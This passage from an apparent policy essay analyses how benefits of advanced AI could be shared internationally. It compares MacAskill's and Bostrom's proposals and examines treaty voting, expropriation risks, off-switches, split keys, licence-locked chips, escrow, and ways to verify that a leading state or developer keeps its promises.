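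A share can still be enough if the owners stay on good terms. Belgium and Spain also lacked access to Eurodif's technology, and they got their fuel because neither fell out with France. A third of the votes might not have helped Iran, since France would hardly have supplied a hostile government in the 1980s just because it had lost a vote. A plant near Tehran would have protected Iran, which is why France would never have agreed to build one.

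Urenco's three members had leverage before they shared ownership. Each had its own centrifuge programme in 1970 and could have carried on alone, so the treaty preserved an existing balance. In Intelsat, the Europeans started with little technology and gained control over time, which makes it the more encouraging case for countries that are behind. But the United States allowed this because it needed their ground stations and wanted their goodwill.

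The Urenco treaty also has a rule that makes it harder for one member to build a private lead and become dominant. A member that wants to start new centrifuge research for commercial purposes must first offer it to the joint company, and may go ahead alone only if the company does not accept within four months. Even then, it must offer the company the results on fair terms before using them itself. But after the first ten years any member could leave on one year's notice, and the rule has never covered military work.

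## Proposals for international ownership of advanced AI

Two recent proposals would give foreigners a share in whatever organisation builds artificial general intelligence. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, wants governments to own a joint project modelled on Intelsat. Nick Bostrom would let people and governments everywhere buy shares in ordinary AI companies. MacAskill and Bostrom care at least as much about safety and preventing dictatorship as about money. As a way to share the gains, however, a share is worth little if the host country can block the payments.

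### MacAskill's joint project

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) comes with a draft treaty. The project's founders would be the United States and eight allies: Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build the models, and members would stop training frontier models outside it. MacAskill says he is almost certainly wrong about the details and does not plan to develop the idea further.

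The United States would get 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning mainly those that have not trained a model with more than 10²⁷ operations (about 50 times what GPT-4 used) without permission. Other countries and large companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages.

Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. If the project raised $1 trillion, roughly what MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost by the end of the decade, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other founders about $19 billion each on average. Countries in good standing would pay nothing for their 10 per cent, half of which would be divided equally between them and half by population. Kenya would own about 0.06 per cent, so if the project paid out $1 trillion in a year, it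 would receive about $600 million, or $11 per person. The sum is small, but no AI company or summit has offered Kenya a definite claim.

### Who could vote to stop the payments

Most decisions in MacAskill's proposed project would need a simple majority of votes. Votes are allocated by equity, and the United States would have enough to make these decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so the United States would need the support of five of the other eight.

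Companies can own shares but cannot vote, so the American share of the votes depends on who buys the 23 per cent.

| Holder | Share of equity | Share of votes if countries buy the 23% | Share of votes if companies buy the 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 52% | 67.5% |
| Other eight founders | 15% | 15% | 19.5% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Buyers of the rest | 23% | 23% | 0% |

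Suppose first that countries buy all of the remaining 33 per cent. The United States and the eight other founders together have 67 per cent of the votes, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision, so they fall short if even one typical founder drops out. If the other founders hold equal parts of their 15 per cent, the United States and five of them have 61.4 per cent and need another 5.3 points from other countries. All the countries except the United States have 48 per cent combined and cannot pass anything without it. But any four of the other founders can block a major decision, however the rest vote.

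If companies buy the 23 per cent instead, the United States has more than two-thirds of the votes by itself. It reaches two-thirds once companies have bought 22 of the 23 points. The founders' test in MacAskill's main proposal would still protect the others, but his draft treaty omits it. Under the draft, the United States could then make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

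The United States might need even fewer company purchases to have two-thirds of the votes. The draft mentions influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership, so the countries that hold the free 10 per cent may have no vote. If they don't, the United States would reach two-thirds once companies had bought 12 points.

This directly affects payment, because one of the major decisions is whether a non-member is in good standing. If the United States wanted to cut off Kenya, Kenya would depend on four founders being willing to refuse or, under the draft, would have no one to depend on. The draft also provides no court where Kenya could appeal.

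The United States might be able to withhold profits without expelling anyone. MacAskill's list of major decisions covers the choice of AI company, the release of models and the treaty's enforcement, but not how much profit to distribute. Unless members added that to the list, the United States could, without breaching the treaty, vote alone to spend all the profit on the next model and pay shareholders nothing. A minimum payout in the treaty would largely fix this, provided that amendments also needed the founders' consent.

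MacAskill deliberately left the United States in charge of most decisions. According to Forethought, the core idea is to give other countries meaningful influence over only a few, which makes the plan easier for the United States to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. He may be right that the United States would accept no less control, but if so, payment ought to be one of the few decisions other countries can influence.

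### Bostrom's open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) describes his model as close to what already exists. One or more AI companies, probably American, would sell shares worldwide, including to China and other rivals, perhaps with each country limited to 20 per cent. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell.

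A country that buys no shares would get nothing under this model. Bostrom acknowledges that poor people would have little influence, but thinks that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them. He also argues that the likely alternative, an American state project, would be worse. He estimates that world share ownership has a Gini score of about 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything. An American state project would score about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because it would exclude nearly 96 per cent of humanity.

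A buyer also pays for its share of the windfall in advance. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price, so a 0.06 per cent stake, the fraction MacAskill would give Kenya for free, would have cost $900 million. Norway's oil fund, which already owns more than 1 per cent of Alphabet, can easily make purchases of this size. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, says he turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was valued at $1 billion because he worried about encouraging dangerous AI. He objects that Bostrom's model greatly rewards the founders and early investors who accepted that risk. Bostrom replies that governments could tax very large gains more heavily, as long as the rates stay well below 100 per cent.

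Bostrom proposes several defences against expropriation, the government seizure of property. Companies could lobby, hold some intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries and build data centres in several countries. The host could make its promises in laws and treaties. His most distinctive defence is the ownership itself, because politicians and wealthy people with shares would have a personal reason to oppose a seizure. In countries with weak courts, multinationals similarly bring in prominent local families as partners.

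### What a host government could do

The easiest way for the United States to take more of the windfall is to tax it, and courts almost never treat a tax as a seizure of property. Suppose an American company makes $100 before tax and pays out all its after-tax profit as dividends. After the 21 per cent federal corporate tax, it pays out $79. A British investor usually loses 15 per cent of that to American withholding tax and receives about $67, while a Kenyan investor usually loses 30 per cent and receives about $55. If Congress raised the corporate rate to 50 per cent, the Kenyan would receive $35.

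Foreign governments are mostly exempt from the withholding tax, but Congress can end this exemption too. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised taxes on investors, including governments, from countries whose taxes it considered unfair to American companies. Congress dropped the clause after other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from parts of a global minimum tax. Those countries had something to offer, but they might not if the United States were dominant.

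Nationalisation is harder. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property, and it protects foreign owners as well. Presidents also cannot simply seize companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court made Harry Truman give back the steel mills he had taken over during the Korean War, because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

Compensation for seized shares replaces their market value, which may be far less than the windfall. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, warns that the government might be able to take control for much less than the $1.4 trillion Anthropic was then hoping to be worth. Suppose a company has a one in ten chance of being worth $20 trillion and is otherwise worthless. Its fair price is $2 trillion. If the government seizes it now, someone who owns 1 per cent gets $20 billion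 and loses the chance of $200 billion. That would be a fair trade if the timing were random, but officials who see the company's models before the public does could wait to seize it until they knew it had succeeded.

The US government can also acquire part of a company at a discount. In 2025 it bought about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel for less than the market price, mostly in return for grants it had already awarded but not yet paid. Existing shareholders, in the United States and abroad, paid for the discount.

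Bostrom's defences are weakest against restrictions on foreign owners. A committee of American officials can force a foreign owner to sell on national security grounds, as it did with the Chinese owner of the dating app Grindr. The owner receives the sale price but no part of later gains. The president can also freeze foreigners' assets in an emergency, and courts have usually held that a freeze is not a taking that requires compensation. The United States froze Russian state assets in 2022, and in 2024 Congress authorised the president to confiscate them.

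The influential American shareholders in Bostrom's model would probably resist nationalisation, because they would lose their own shares. They would have much less reason to resist a tax on foreigners' dividends, or a forced sale that let them buy foreigners' shares cheaply. Under his model, a British pension fund is therefore safest when the US government cannot hurt it without hurting Americans too.

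### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic's stock-market debut in November brought the world closer to Bostrom's model. Before then, outsiders could mostly invest only by invitation or through shares in a part-owner such as Amazon. Now a pension fund in Seoul can buy Anthropic shares on an exchange. Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for ordinary investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). SpaceX, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, raised $75 billion in its listing in June (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). OpenAI is expected to follow in 2027, so governments will soon be able to buy shares in most of the contenders without knowing which one will win.

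Anthropic sold only about 5 per cent of the company, and buyers got little say over its board. Until it pays dividends, investors can profit only by selling their shares, which depends on other people trusting that the shares' claim on the company will be honoured.

The listing also did not change the American government's powers. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that restrictions like the June order against Claude Fable 5 could happen again, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The prospectus also described the Defense Department's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. A federal court ruled in August that this designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a guide for investors. The ruling supports Bostrom's trust in American courts, although the plaintiff was an American company.

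Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei promised after the listing that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure" on safety. Even if he keeps that promise, he cannot exempt Anthropic's foreign shareholders from a government tax or asset freeze.

### Claims on a state that no one can challenge

A share is a legal claim, and under both MacAskill's and Bostrom's plans the United States would have the most control over whether it was honoured. If AI gave the United States a decisive advantage, foreign shareholders would be relying on American law to restrain the American government.

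Bostrom replies that American property rights are more secure than American promises to other governments. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 and 1944 to cooperate on atomic energy during and after the war, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from technology it had helped to develop. Even when the Senate has ratified a treaty, American courts follow a later act of Congress that conflicts with it. This is a serious objection to MacAskill's plan, which depends on a treaty.

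Another of Bostrom's examples gives his proposal less support. The United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux in 1868 and took them in 1877, after the discovery of gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded compensation under the Fifth Amendment, the protection Bostrom wants foreign shareholders to rely on. The money came 103 years late, and the Sioux have refused it because they want the land.

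According to *open global investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate, Bostrom has also answered doubts about American commitments by pointing to the strong demand for American bonds. But the United States pays its bondholders partly because it will need to borrow again, as the English Crown did after 1688. A government with enormous AI revenue might not need to. The demand for bonds is therefore good evidence that the United States will keep its commitments over the next ten years, but much weaker evidence that a dominant country would keep its promises.

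MacAskill relies less on law. He wants to give each founder access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and to divide the model weights among the founders so that the United States could not take the project for itself. He concedes in a footnote to another posting of the plan, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, that the United States might refuse the switches. He also hopes it would have little reason to cheat, since it would control most decisions anyway and could share the costs, recruit foreign talent and secure its chip supply. The last three reasons apply mainly while the project is being built.

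MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, add an argument for involving several governments. If four countries had to agree, and each independently had a 20 per cent chance of a leader who would try to turn the project into a dictatorship, the chance that all four had such leaders would be 0.16 per cent. By the same reasoning, a promise is somewhat safer if several governments would have to agree to break it, although allied governments might give in to American pressure together. This does not protect the payments if the United States can set them alone.

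They also expect that if a private company came close to AGI, its government would step in and hastily create a state project without foreign partners. Foreign shareholders would then depend on a compensation claim just when their shares were becoming most valuable.

MacAskill's treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. He and Hadshar want to leave hard questions until people have more time to think and AI to help them. But Intelsat's members renegotiated while the American lead was shrinking. If the American lead kept growing after AGI, the treaty's other members would bargain when they had the least to offer. They would do better to set their payments first and leave the rest of the constitution until later.

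### Building a rival model

Middle powers would have more to bargain with if they could build a good model without the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, argues that these countries could do so together. It calls them "bridge powers" because they have talent, data and chips, but not enough to keep up individually. The countries would share the cost of training models, and each could run them for its own citizens.

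*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article about the memo, compares training a model to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. If each member received the weights, it would have its share of the benefits at home without waiting for a dividend. The memo does not commit to this and leaves members to decide whether to license the models, release them openly or run them centrally.

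Abecassis and colleagues project these costs for a single leading training run and a single leading computing cluster:

| Year | Training run | Computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that buying a new leading cluster every year from 2026 to 2028 would cost about $37 billion. That looks affordable given that the European Union has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing, but the estimates extrapolate from past trends, and the researchers warn readers to treat them with caution. They also cite Amodei's much higher forecast of $5 billion to $10 billion for a training run in 2026. Leicht's figure of $500 billion is probably closer to the full cost, because leading companies do many runs and experiments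 a year and pay a lot for staff.

The partners would also start far behind. In the October 2025 data that the memo uses, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the other G7 countries had 79,000, less than a third of what Stargate UAE's first phase should have. Five planned European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each would narrow the gap if governments ran them as one project.

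The argument that an international project could recruit top researchers is weaker than it sounds. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but a Canadian who has spent 15 years in California counts towards that figure. Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract these researchers with good salaries, enough computing power and a more responsible mission. Some would surely come, but they would lose access to the best models and the largest clusters.

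Even a model a year behind the best would help its owners in negotiations. If the United States stopped paying dividends or cut off access, they could keep their hospitals and companies running on their own system and offer it to other countries. That would raise V, the value of what others can withdraw after a breach. MacAskill suggests that threatening to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European aircraft maker that broke Boeing's dominance, could help bring the United States into his project. Open models already provide some of this protection at almost no cost, so the partners would be paying mainly for the assurance that nobody could cut off their supply by ending releases.

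MacAskill's project would take that bargaining power away from countries that joined, because they would need its permission to train large models. Bostrom's proposal would let them keep it, since a government could buy American shares and also invest in a rival. Abecassis and colleagues assume that the partners would still have access to advanced chips, many of which American companies sell. The United States could refuse to license the next generation for export, so the partners have good reason to buy chips before they need them.

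## Placing data centres and model weights outside one state's control

A foreign shareholder in an American AI project relies on the United States to honour the claim. The promise would be safer if the United States had already given other countries control of something it needed, because it would lose that thing if it broke its word. Several proposals would do this with the physical parts of AI by putting data centres abroad, giving several governments off-switches, or locking a model so that no government could open it alone.

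### Hostages in contracts

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), the economist Oliver Williamson studied companies that give each other hostages, meaning assets that the other side keeps or destroys if the deal fails. He focused on contracts that courts enforce badly, so his account suits promises between states, which seldom have a court above them.

In his model, with illustrative numbers, a manufacturer can fill an order with ordinary machines for $60 million. It can also buy a special machine for $10 million, which is useless for anything else, and fill the order for another $30 million. The buyer may find that the order is worth anything from nothing to $100 million, and can cancel after the manufacturer has bought the machine. If cancelling is free, the manufacturer must charge $50 million to break even, because half of its customers will cancel. If the buyer puts down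 a $10 million deposit and loses it by cancelling, the manufacturer can charge $40 million. The buyer's expected gain rises from $12.5 million to $14.5 million, so it offers the deposit out of self-interest.

Williamson warns that if a hostage is worth as much to the holder as to the giver, as money is, the holder might contrive a breach in order to keep it. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally and must hand one over does better to send the ugly one, since the holder will be less tempted to keep her. An off-switch for an American data centre, held by the Netherlands, would also create little temptation, because using it without cause would hurt the United States but gain the Netherlands nothing. For the same reason, the Netherlands might hesitate to use the switch even with good cause.

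It also matters which side gives the hostage. Iran's loan to Eurodif was a hostage too, but Iran gave it to the side making the promise.

### Data centres and off-switches

Forethought proposes a joint project founded by the United States and eight allies, with half of its computing power on American soil and half in the allies' countries. A host country can cut a data centre's electricity or seize the site. Companies already build data centres abroad, as in Abu Dhabi, so this arrangement needs no new technology.

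How strong this hold is depends on what the foreign sites do. If the largest training cluster is in Texas and the sites abroad only run models for customers, the United States could lose every foreign site and still train the next model. Spreading one training run over several countries would strengthen the hold, but it is hard at full scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. The best models are far larger.

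Forethought also proposes giving the leaders of all nine founding countries access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The United States might refuse. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. But then no other founder could shut down the United States' chips, and a founder that destroyed its own would lose its means of running the model, so it would probably do so only if the United States was about to seize them.

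### Splitting the key to a model

Forethought would also encrypt the model weights, if technically feasible, so that at least two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) would have to agree to unlock them. It suggests using a cryptographic method called Shamir's Secret Sharing.

In a simple case of the method, any two people must be able to recover a secret number, say 7. A computer draws a straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by a random amount with each step, say 3. It gives the first person the height after one step (10), the second the height after two steps (13), the third the height after three (16), and so on. Any two of them can redraw the line and see where it starts. One person alone has a single point, and a line through that point could start at any height.

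For six of nine, the computer uses a curve that takes six points to pin down, and gives each founder one point. Any six founders can redraw the curve and read off the key. With only five points, exactly one curve fits each possible key, and every key remains equally likely, so five founders together know no more than an outsider. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic that makes this exactly true.)

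Unlocking the weights would require the agreement of six of the nine founders, and the United States would not have to be one of them. Any four founders could keep the model locked by refusing.

Splitting the key protects a stored copy of the weights. But to run the model, a data centre has to load the weights onto chips in usable form, and they are then only as secure as those chips. Some AI chips have a sealed area that hides data even from the machine's owner, but Ansari says this protection does not yet work across the many chips a frontier model needs.

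### Chips that need a licence

A government could control an off-switch built into the chips. A licence-controlled chip stops or slows down unless it regularly receives a coded signature from whoever holds the licensing keys. In one version Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips with the right security features could support this within a year through a change to their built-in software, though with limited protection against someone with physical access to the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger design that would build thousands of small security blocks into each new chip. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the transistors in an Nvidia H100.

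Many of these designs would not help recipients, because the promiser would control the licences. *Near-Term Enforcement* puts a regulator enforcing export controls in charge of them, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes regular authorisation from the provider of the computing power. If Britain bought chips that needed an American licence, the United States could disable them by withholding it. A middle power should therefore find out who controls the licences before it buys chips.

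Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that several governments share control over the rules AI chips enforce. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that enforces the agreed rules, and changing them would require signatures from all or most of the governments involved. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each build their own version of that processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude.

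They also describe a use particularly suited to benefit sharing. A leader could copy its best model onto sealed chips in Britain or Kenya. The hosts could use the model in private and the leader could not take it back, but nobody there could extract the weights or remove the safeguards. This would be more secure for recipients than API access, and easier for a leader to accept than handing over the weights.

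None of this is ready. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such features would take 18 months to four years, and that getting them into enough chips would take another four years. If full development began in January 2027, the work would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A serious flaw found later could mean replacing millions of chips, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

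### Money and shares in escrow

A leader could also deposit money with a neutral party, which would pay it to the recipients if the leader broke its promise. In January 1981, as part of the deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran, Iran agreed to put $1 billion of its assets into an account in the Netherlands to pay Americans who won claims against it, and to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The account paid out more than $2 billion, but Iran stopped refilling it in the early 1990s, and the tribunal hearing the claims ruled in 2000 that this broke the agreement. The account secured only the money already deposited, not Iran's promise to add more.

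A deposit would have to be very large to deter a dominant leader from breaking its promise. Suppose the leader owes $50 billion a year and values each year at 0.9 times the one before. The present value of all its future payments is then 50 / (1 − 0.9) = $500 billion, so a smaller deposit would not stop it from ending the payments permanently. Shares could grow with the leader's profits, but a share in an American company is a claim under American law even if the certificate is in Zurich. Gold or foreign bonds would be out of the American government's reach, but their value would not grow with an AI windfall.

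| Device | What recipients would hold | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in several countries | Sites and electricity | In commercial use |
| Split key to stored weights | A piece of the key each | Method known since 1979; sealing a large model while it runs is unsolved |
| Licences through existing chips' software | A signature, if governments share the keys | Perhaps a year's work; limited protection |
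| Off-switches built into new chips | A signature, if governments share the keys | Needs research and development |
| Joint approval of each training run | A signature | Speculative, with no prototype, by Ansari's rating |
| Escrow | Money or shares | Ordinary finance |

### If the leader breaks the deal

Suppose the nine founders build their project as Forethought proposes, except that the United States refuses to let the others switch off its sites. Half the chips are in the United States, and six founders must agree to unlock the weights. The United States then stops sharing profits and takes over everything the project has on its territory.

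- It keeps its sites and power supply, half of the chips, most of the engineers, and what they know about training the model.
- It loses the chips abroad, its partners' money and, if no unlocked copy is within its reach, the model itself.

Retraining a replacement takes roughly

t = P + fT / s

Here T is the length of the original run, f is the share of the project's chips it used, s is the share the United States still has, and P is the time for preparation and testing. Belfield says the most capable systems take months to train and use a large fraction of a company's computing power. If T is 4 months, f is 0.8, s is 0.5 and P is 2 months, a replacement takes 2 + (4 × 0.8 / 0.5) = 8.4 months.

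| Case | Time to replace the model |
|---|---|
| American chips still work | 8.4 months |
| Better methods have halved the computation needed | 5.2 months |
| Partners can disable the American chips, as Forethought proposes, and new ones take a year to arrive | 20.4 months |
| An unlocked copy stays in American hands | None |

In the first case, the other founders could unlock the model and run it on their half of the chips while the United States had no equivalent. This would be a serious penalty, but it would last less than a year. The United States could also choose when to cheat, and would lose least when the locked model was old. In the third case, the new chips would depend on equipment and parts from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, three of the partners the United States had just cheated.

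The last case is the arrangement's weak point. An American data centre has to unlock the model to serve it, so the lock is reliable only if the chips there can keep the unlocked model sealed inside them. Until they can, the founders could run the best model only at sites abroad, and the United States would probably refuse that.

Kenya would have no key or switch of its own in any of these cases, so it would depend on the other founders to use theirs on its behalf.

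### Theft, misuse and attack

More sites mean more places from which someone could steal the model. If each site independently had a 2 per cent chance of a successful theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft across ten sites would be about 18 per cent. Forethought accepts that having more actors could make security harder. Splitting the key helps protect stored copies, because a thief would need six pieces. If each founder had a 5 per cent chance of losing its piece, the chance of losing six would be about one in a million, although a spy agency that could steal one piece could probably steal others. Keeping usable weights at only a few sites would also reduce the risk, but would leave the other hosts with less leverage.

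Private companies are not a very secure alternative. Belfield reported in 2024 that none had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders.

Any government with a switch might also misuse it, for example to win a trade dispute. If each of nine governments had a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a year, the chance that at least one would is about 8.6 per cent. Aarne and Petrie suggest making a licence from any one of several major states enough to keep a chip running, so that no state could disable it alone. This protects against misuse, but if the leader is one of those states, it can license its own chips and the others have lost their hostage. An intermediate rule would keep some protection against both dangers:

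| Signatures needed to run a chip | Refusals needed to stop it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 1 | Any founder can stop any chip |
| 4 of 9 | 6 | Six of the other eight can stop the leader |
| 1 of 9 | 9 | Nobody can stop the leader |

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips could always allow a basic level of use, such as running models that governments have already approved as safe. Hospitals could then keep operating during a dispute.

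Hosts also face physical danger. Iranian attacks damaged commercial data centres in the Gulf in 2026, and Forethought lists strikes on data centres among the threats that countries might make to stop the United States from building AGI alone. Spreading the sites limits the loss from any one attack, but it helps less against pressure from the leader, which may also be the host's main military protector. A Dutch prime minister might not dare to shut down American chips if the United States threatened to stop defending the Netherlands. Licences that expire unless renewed would make a shutdown a little easier, because the Dutch government would only have to refrain from signing the renewal.

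### Getting the leader to agree

The United States has to accept these limits while it can still refuse them. Williamson's buyer offers a deposit because it gets a better price, and the United States could similarly get money, scarce chips and foreign researchers in exchange for its hostages. Forethought adds that allies could make threats, for example to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets to American AI.

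Aarne and Petrie model a race between two blocs that can each keep or break an agreement. They assume that winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance, and that the first bloc to break the agreement has a 75 per cent chance of winning. If losing and catastrophe are both worth zero, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before allowing for catastrophe, against 1 for keeping it. A risk of catastrophe of about 11 per cent is enough to make both blocs keep the agreement. But if the leader is certain to win, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5, and the risk has to reach 33 per cent. Placing data centres and model weights outside the leader's control, as hostages, would help by making its victory less certain, but partners need to obtain them before the leader is certain to win.

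Licence-controlled chips may arrive too late for that. Allies could start with measures available now by asking for large training clusters on their own soil, ownership of the chips in them, and a split key for stored weights. A country about to provide land and electricity to an American AI company can put these terms in the contract before construction starts.

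## Checking whether a promise to share is being kept

Nobody can punish the leader for breaking its word until someone notices the breach. The inequality in the first section assumed that others always notice within a year. If they notice only with probability p, the promiser keeps its promise when

c ≤ p × d(V + L) + R

In that section's example of a promiser that still depends on others, c is 5, d is 0.9, V + L is 8 and R is zero. The right-hand side is then 7.2p, so the promiser keeps its word only if p, the chance of detection, is at least about 70 per cent. Whether recipients can detect a breach that reliably depends on what the promiser promised.

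### What an inspector would measure

The table ranks four kinds of promise from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Promise | What an inspector would measure | What the promiser could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chips in the building, electricity use, speed on a test program | Software updates, licences, the next generation of chips |
| Money | Payments received, and the profits that set the amount | Profits spent on the next model before anyone can share them |
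| Access to models | Release dates, prices, speed and quality in each country | Models on sale to nobody, or only to approved customers |
| A limit on what the developer keeps for itself | Every model in internal use, and the chips running it | Whatever it does with chips the inspector does not know about |

Fixed amounts are much easier to check than shares. If an AI company promises Britain 8,000 chips, British officials can count them. If a joint project promises to put half of its chips abroad, its members must also count the chips in the United States and make sure there are no others. A recipient can see on its bank statement whether a fixed sum has arrived, but checking a percentage of profit requires an auditor who can examine every subsidiary and the prices they charge one another. Stock-market listings help, because listed companies must publish audited accounts. A government's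 AI project would be harder to audit, since part of its budget might be secret.

### The same model on the same day

Suppose a developer promises that foreign customers will get each new model on the same day as Americans, at the same price. Release dates and prices are public, so the main worry is that foreign customers get a weaker model under the same name. To check, an inspector could open ordinary accounts in Ohio and Nairobi, send the same tasks from both, and compare the answers.

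Answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the inspector needs a large sample. If the American version solves a fraction a of the tasks and the Kenyan version a fraction b, the number of tasks needed in each country is about

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

If the American version solves 80 per cent of the tasks and the Kenyan version 75 per cent, the inspector needs about 1,100 tasks in each country to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Detecting a one-point gap would take about 26,000 tasks in each country, which a government could still afford.

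The developer might recognise the inspector's accounts and give them the better model. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. The inspector should therefore test through real customers' accounts.

These tests do not work for models that only approved customers can use. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited Mythos to a small group of partners, such as big technology companies and banks, and was adding another 150 organisations. To check for equal treatment, an inspector would need the applications. Suppose a developer approves 80 per cent of American hospitals within ten days, but 20 per cent of Kenyan hospitals after three months. The inspector could measure that gap, but the developer would probably say that the Kenyan hospitals had weaker security, and it might be right.

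The developer might also say that the model is too dangerous to release. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model which fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Testing could therefore expose a developer that withheld a model which couldn't do what the developer feared, but it could not show that a developer was wrong to withhold a model that passed.

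### Models that nobody can buy

A developer can use a model itself for months before selling it. A 2026 paper from the AI evaluator Apollo Research, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, argues that outsiders who test only the finished model miss some of the worst dangers, which may arise while the developer is using it internally. The paper is concerned with safety, but internal use also matters for sharing, because a developer could sell every released model on equal terms and still keep the most profitable uses of its best one for itself.

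To detect this, an inspector would have to account for the developer's chips. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the developer can show that customers, declared training runs and maintenance took up 68 million of them. If the model can design a profitable drug using 10,000 chips for a week, or 1.68 million chip-hours, the remaining 4 million, less than 6 per cent of the total, would be enough to design two. To rule out even one, the developer's records would have to be accurate to about 2 per cent of the total.

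The inspector would also have to check that the records were accurate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests rerunning some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it. The paper calls building such a data centre "a tall order".

### What is ready and what needs years of work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, includes benefit sharing among the kinds of rules that governments could verify. It describes six largely independent methods: security features in chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. The three that rely on people need little preparation. Cheats could probably evade the three technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems.

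Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reach similar conclusions. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. One version of the add-on processor that Aarne and Petrie want to attach to chips could be ready for existing hardware in less than two years. Most of the other methods need years of research. These estimates assume that governments badly want an agreement. Scher and Thiergart's report does not cover benefit sharing.

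Most of this research is about how the United States and China could prove to each other that neither is secretly training a dangerous model. There, inspectors have to search for something a government is hiding. Recipients of benefits can often make their task easier by putting the burden of proof on the promiser. A contract could require full payment unless the company shows that it owes less. The harder inspection methods are needed mainly for promises about shares and equal treatment, because those depend on what the promiser has kept for itself.

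Whistleblowers are probably the best available check on internal use. If 50 employees know that their company is breaking its promise, and each independently has a 3 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one does, which is above the 70 per cent needed in the example. With ten employees the chance is only 26 per cent, and ten might be enough to run the project if AI did most of the work. Employees who own stock would also lose money if the company had to share more, which might discourage them from reporting.

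Spying favours countries that are already powerful. The United States could probably learn a good deal about a Chinese developer without permission, but Kenya could not learn much about an American one. The RAND paper also warns that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power, and suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the inspectors' equipment.

### How companies kept their 2023 commitments

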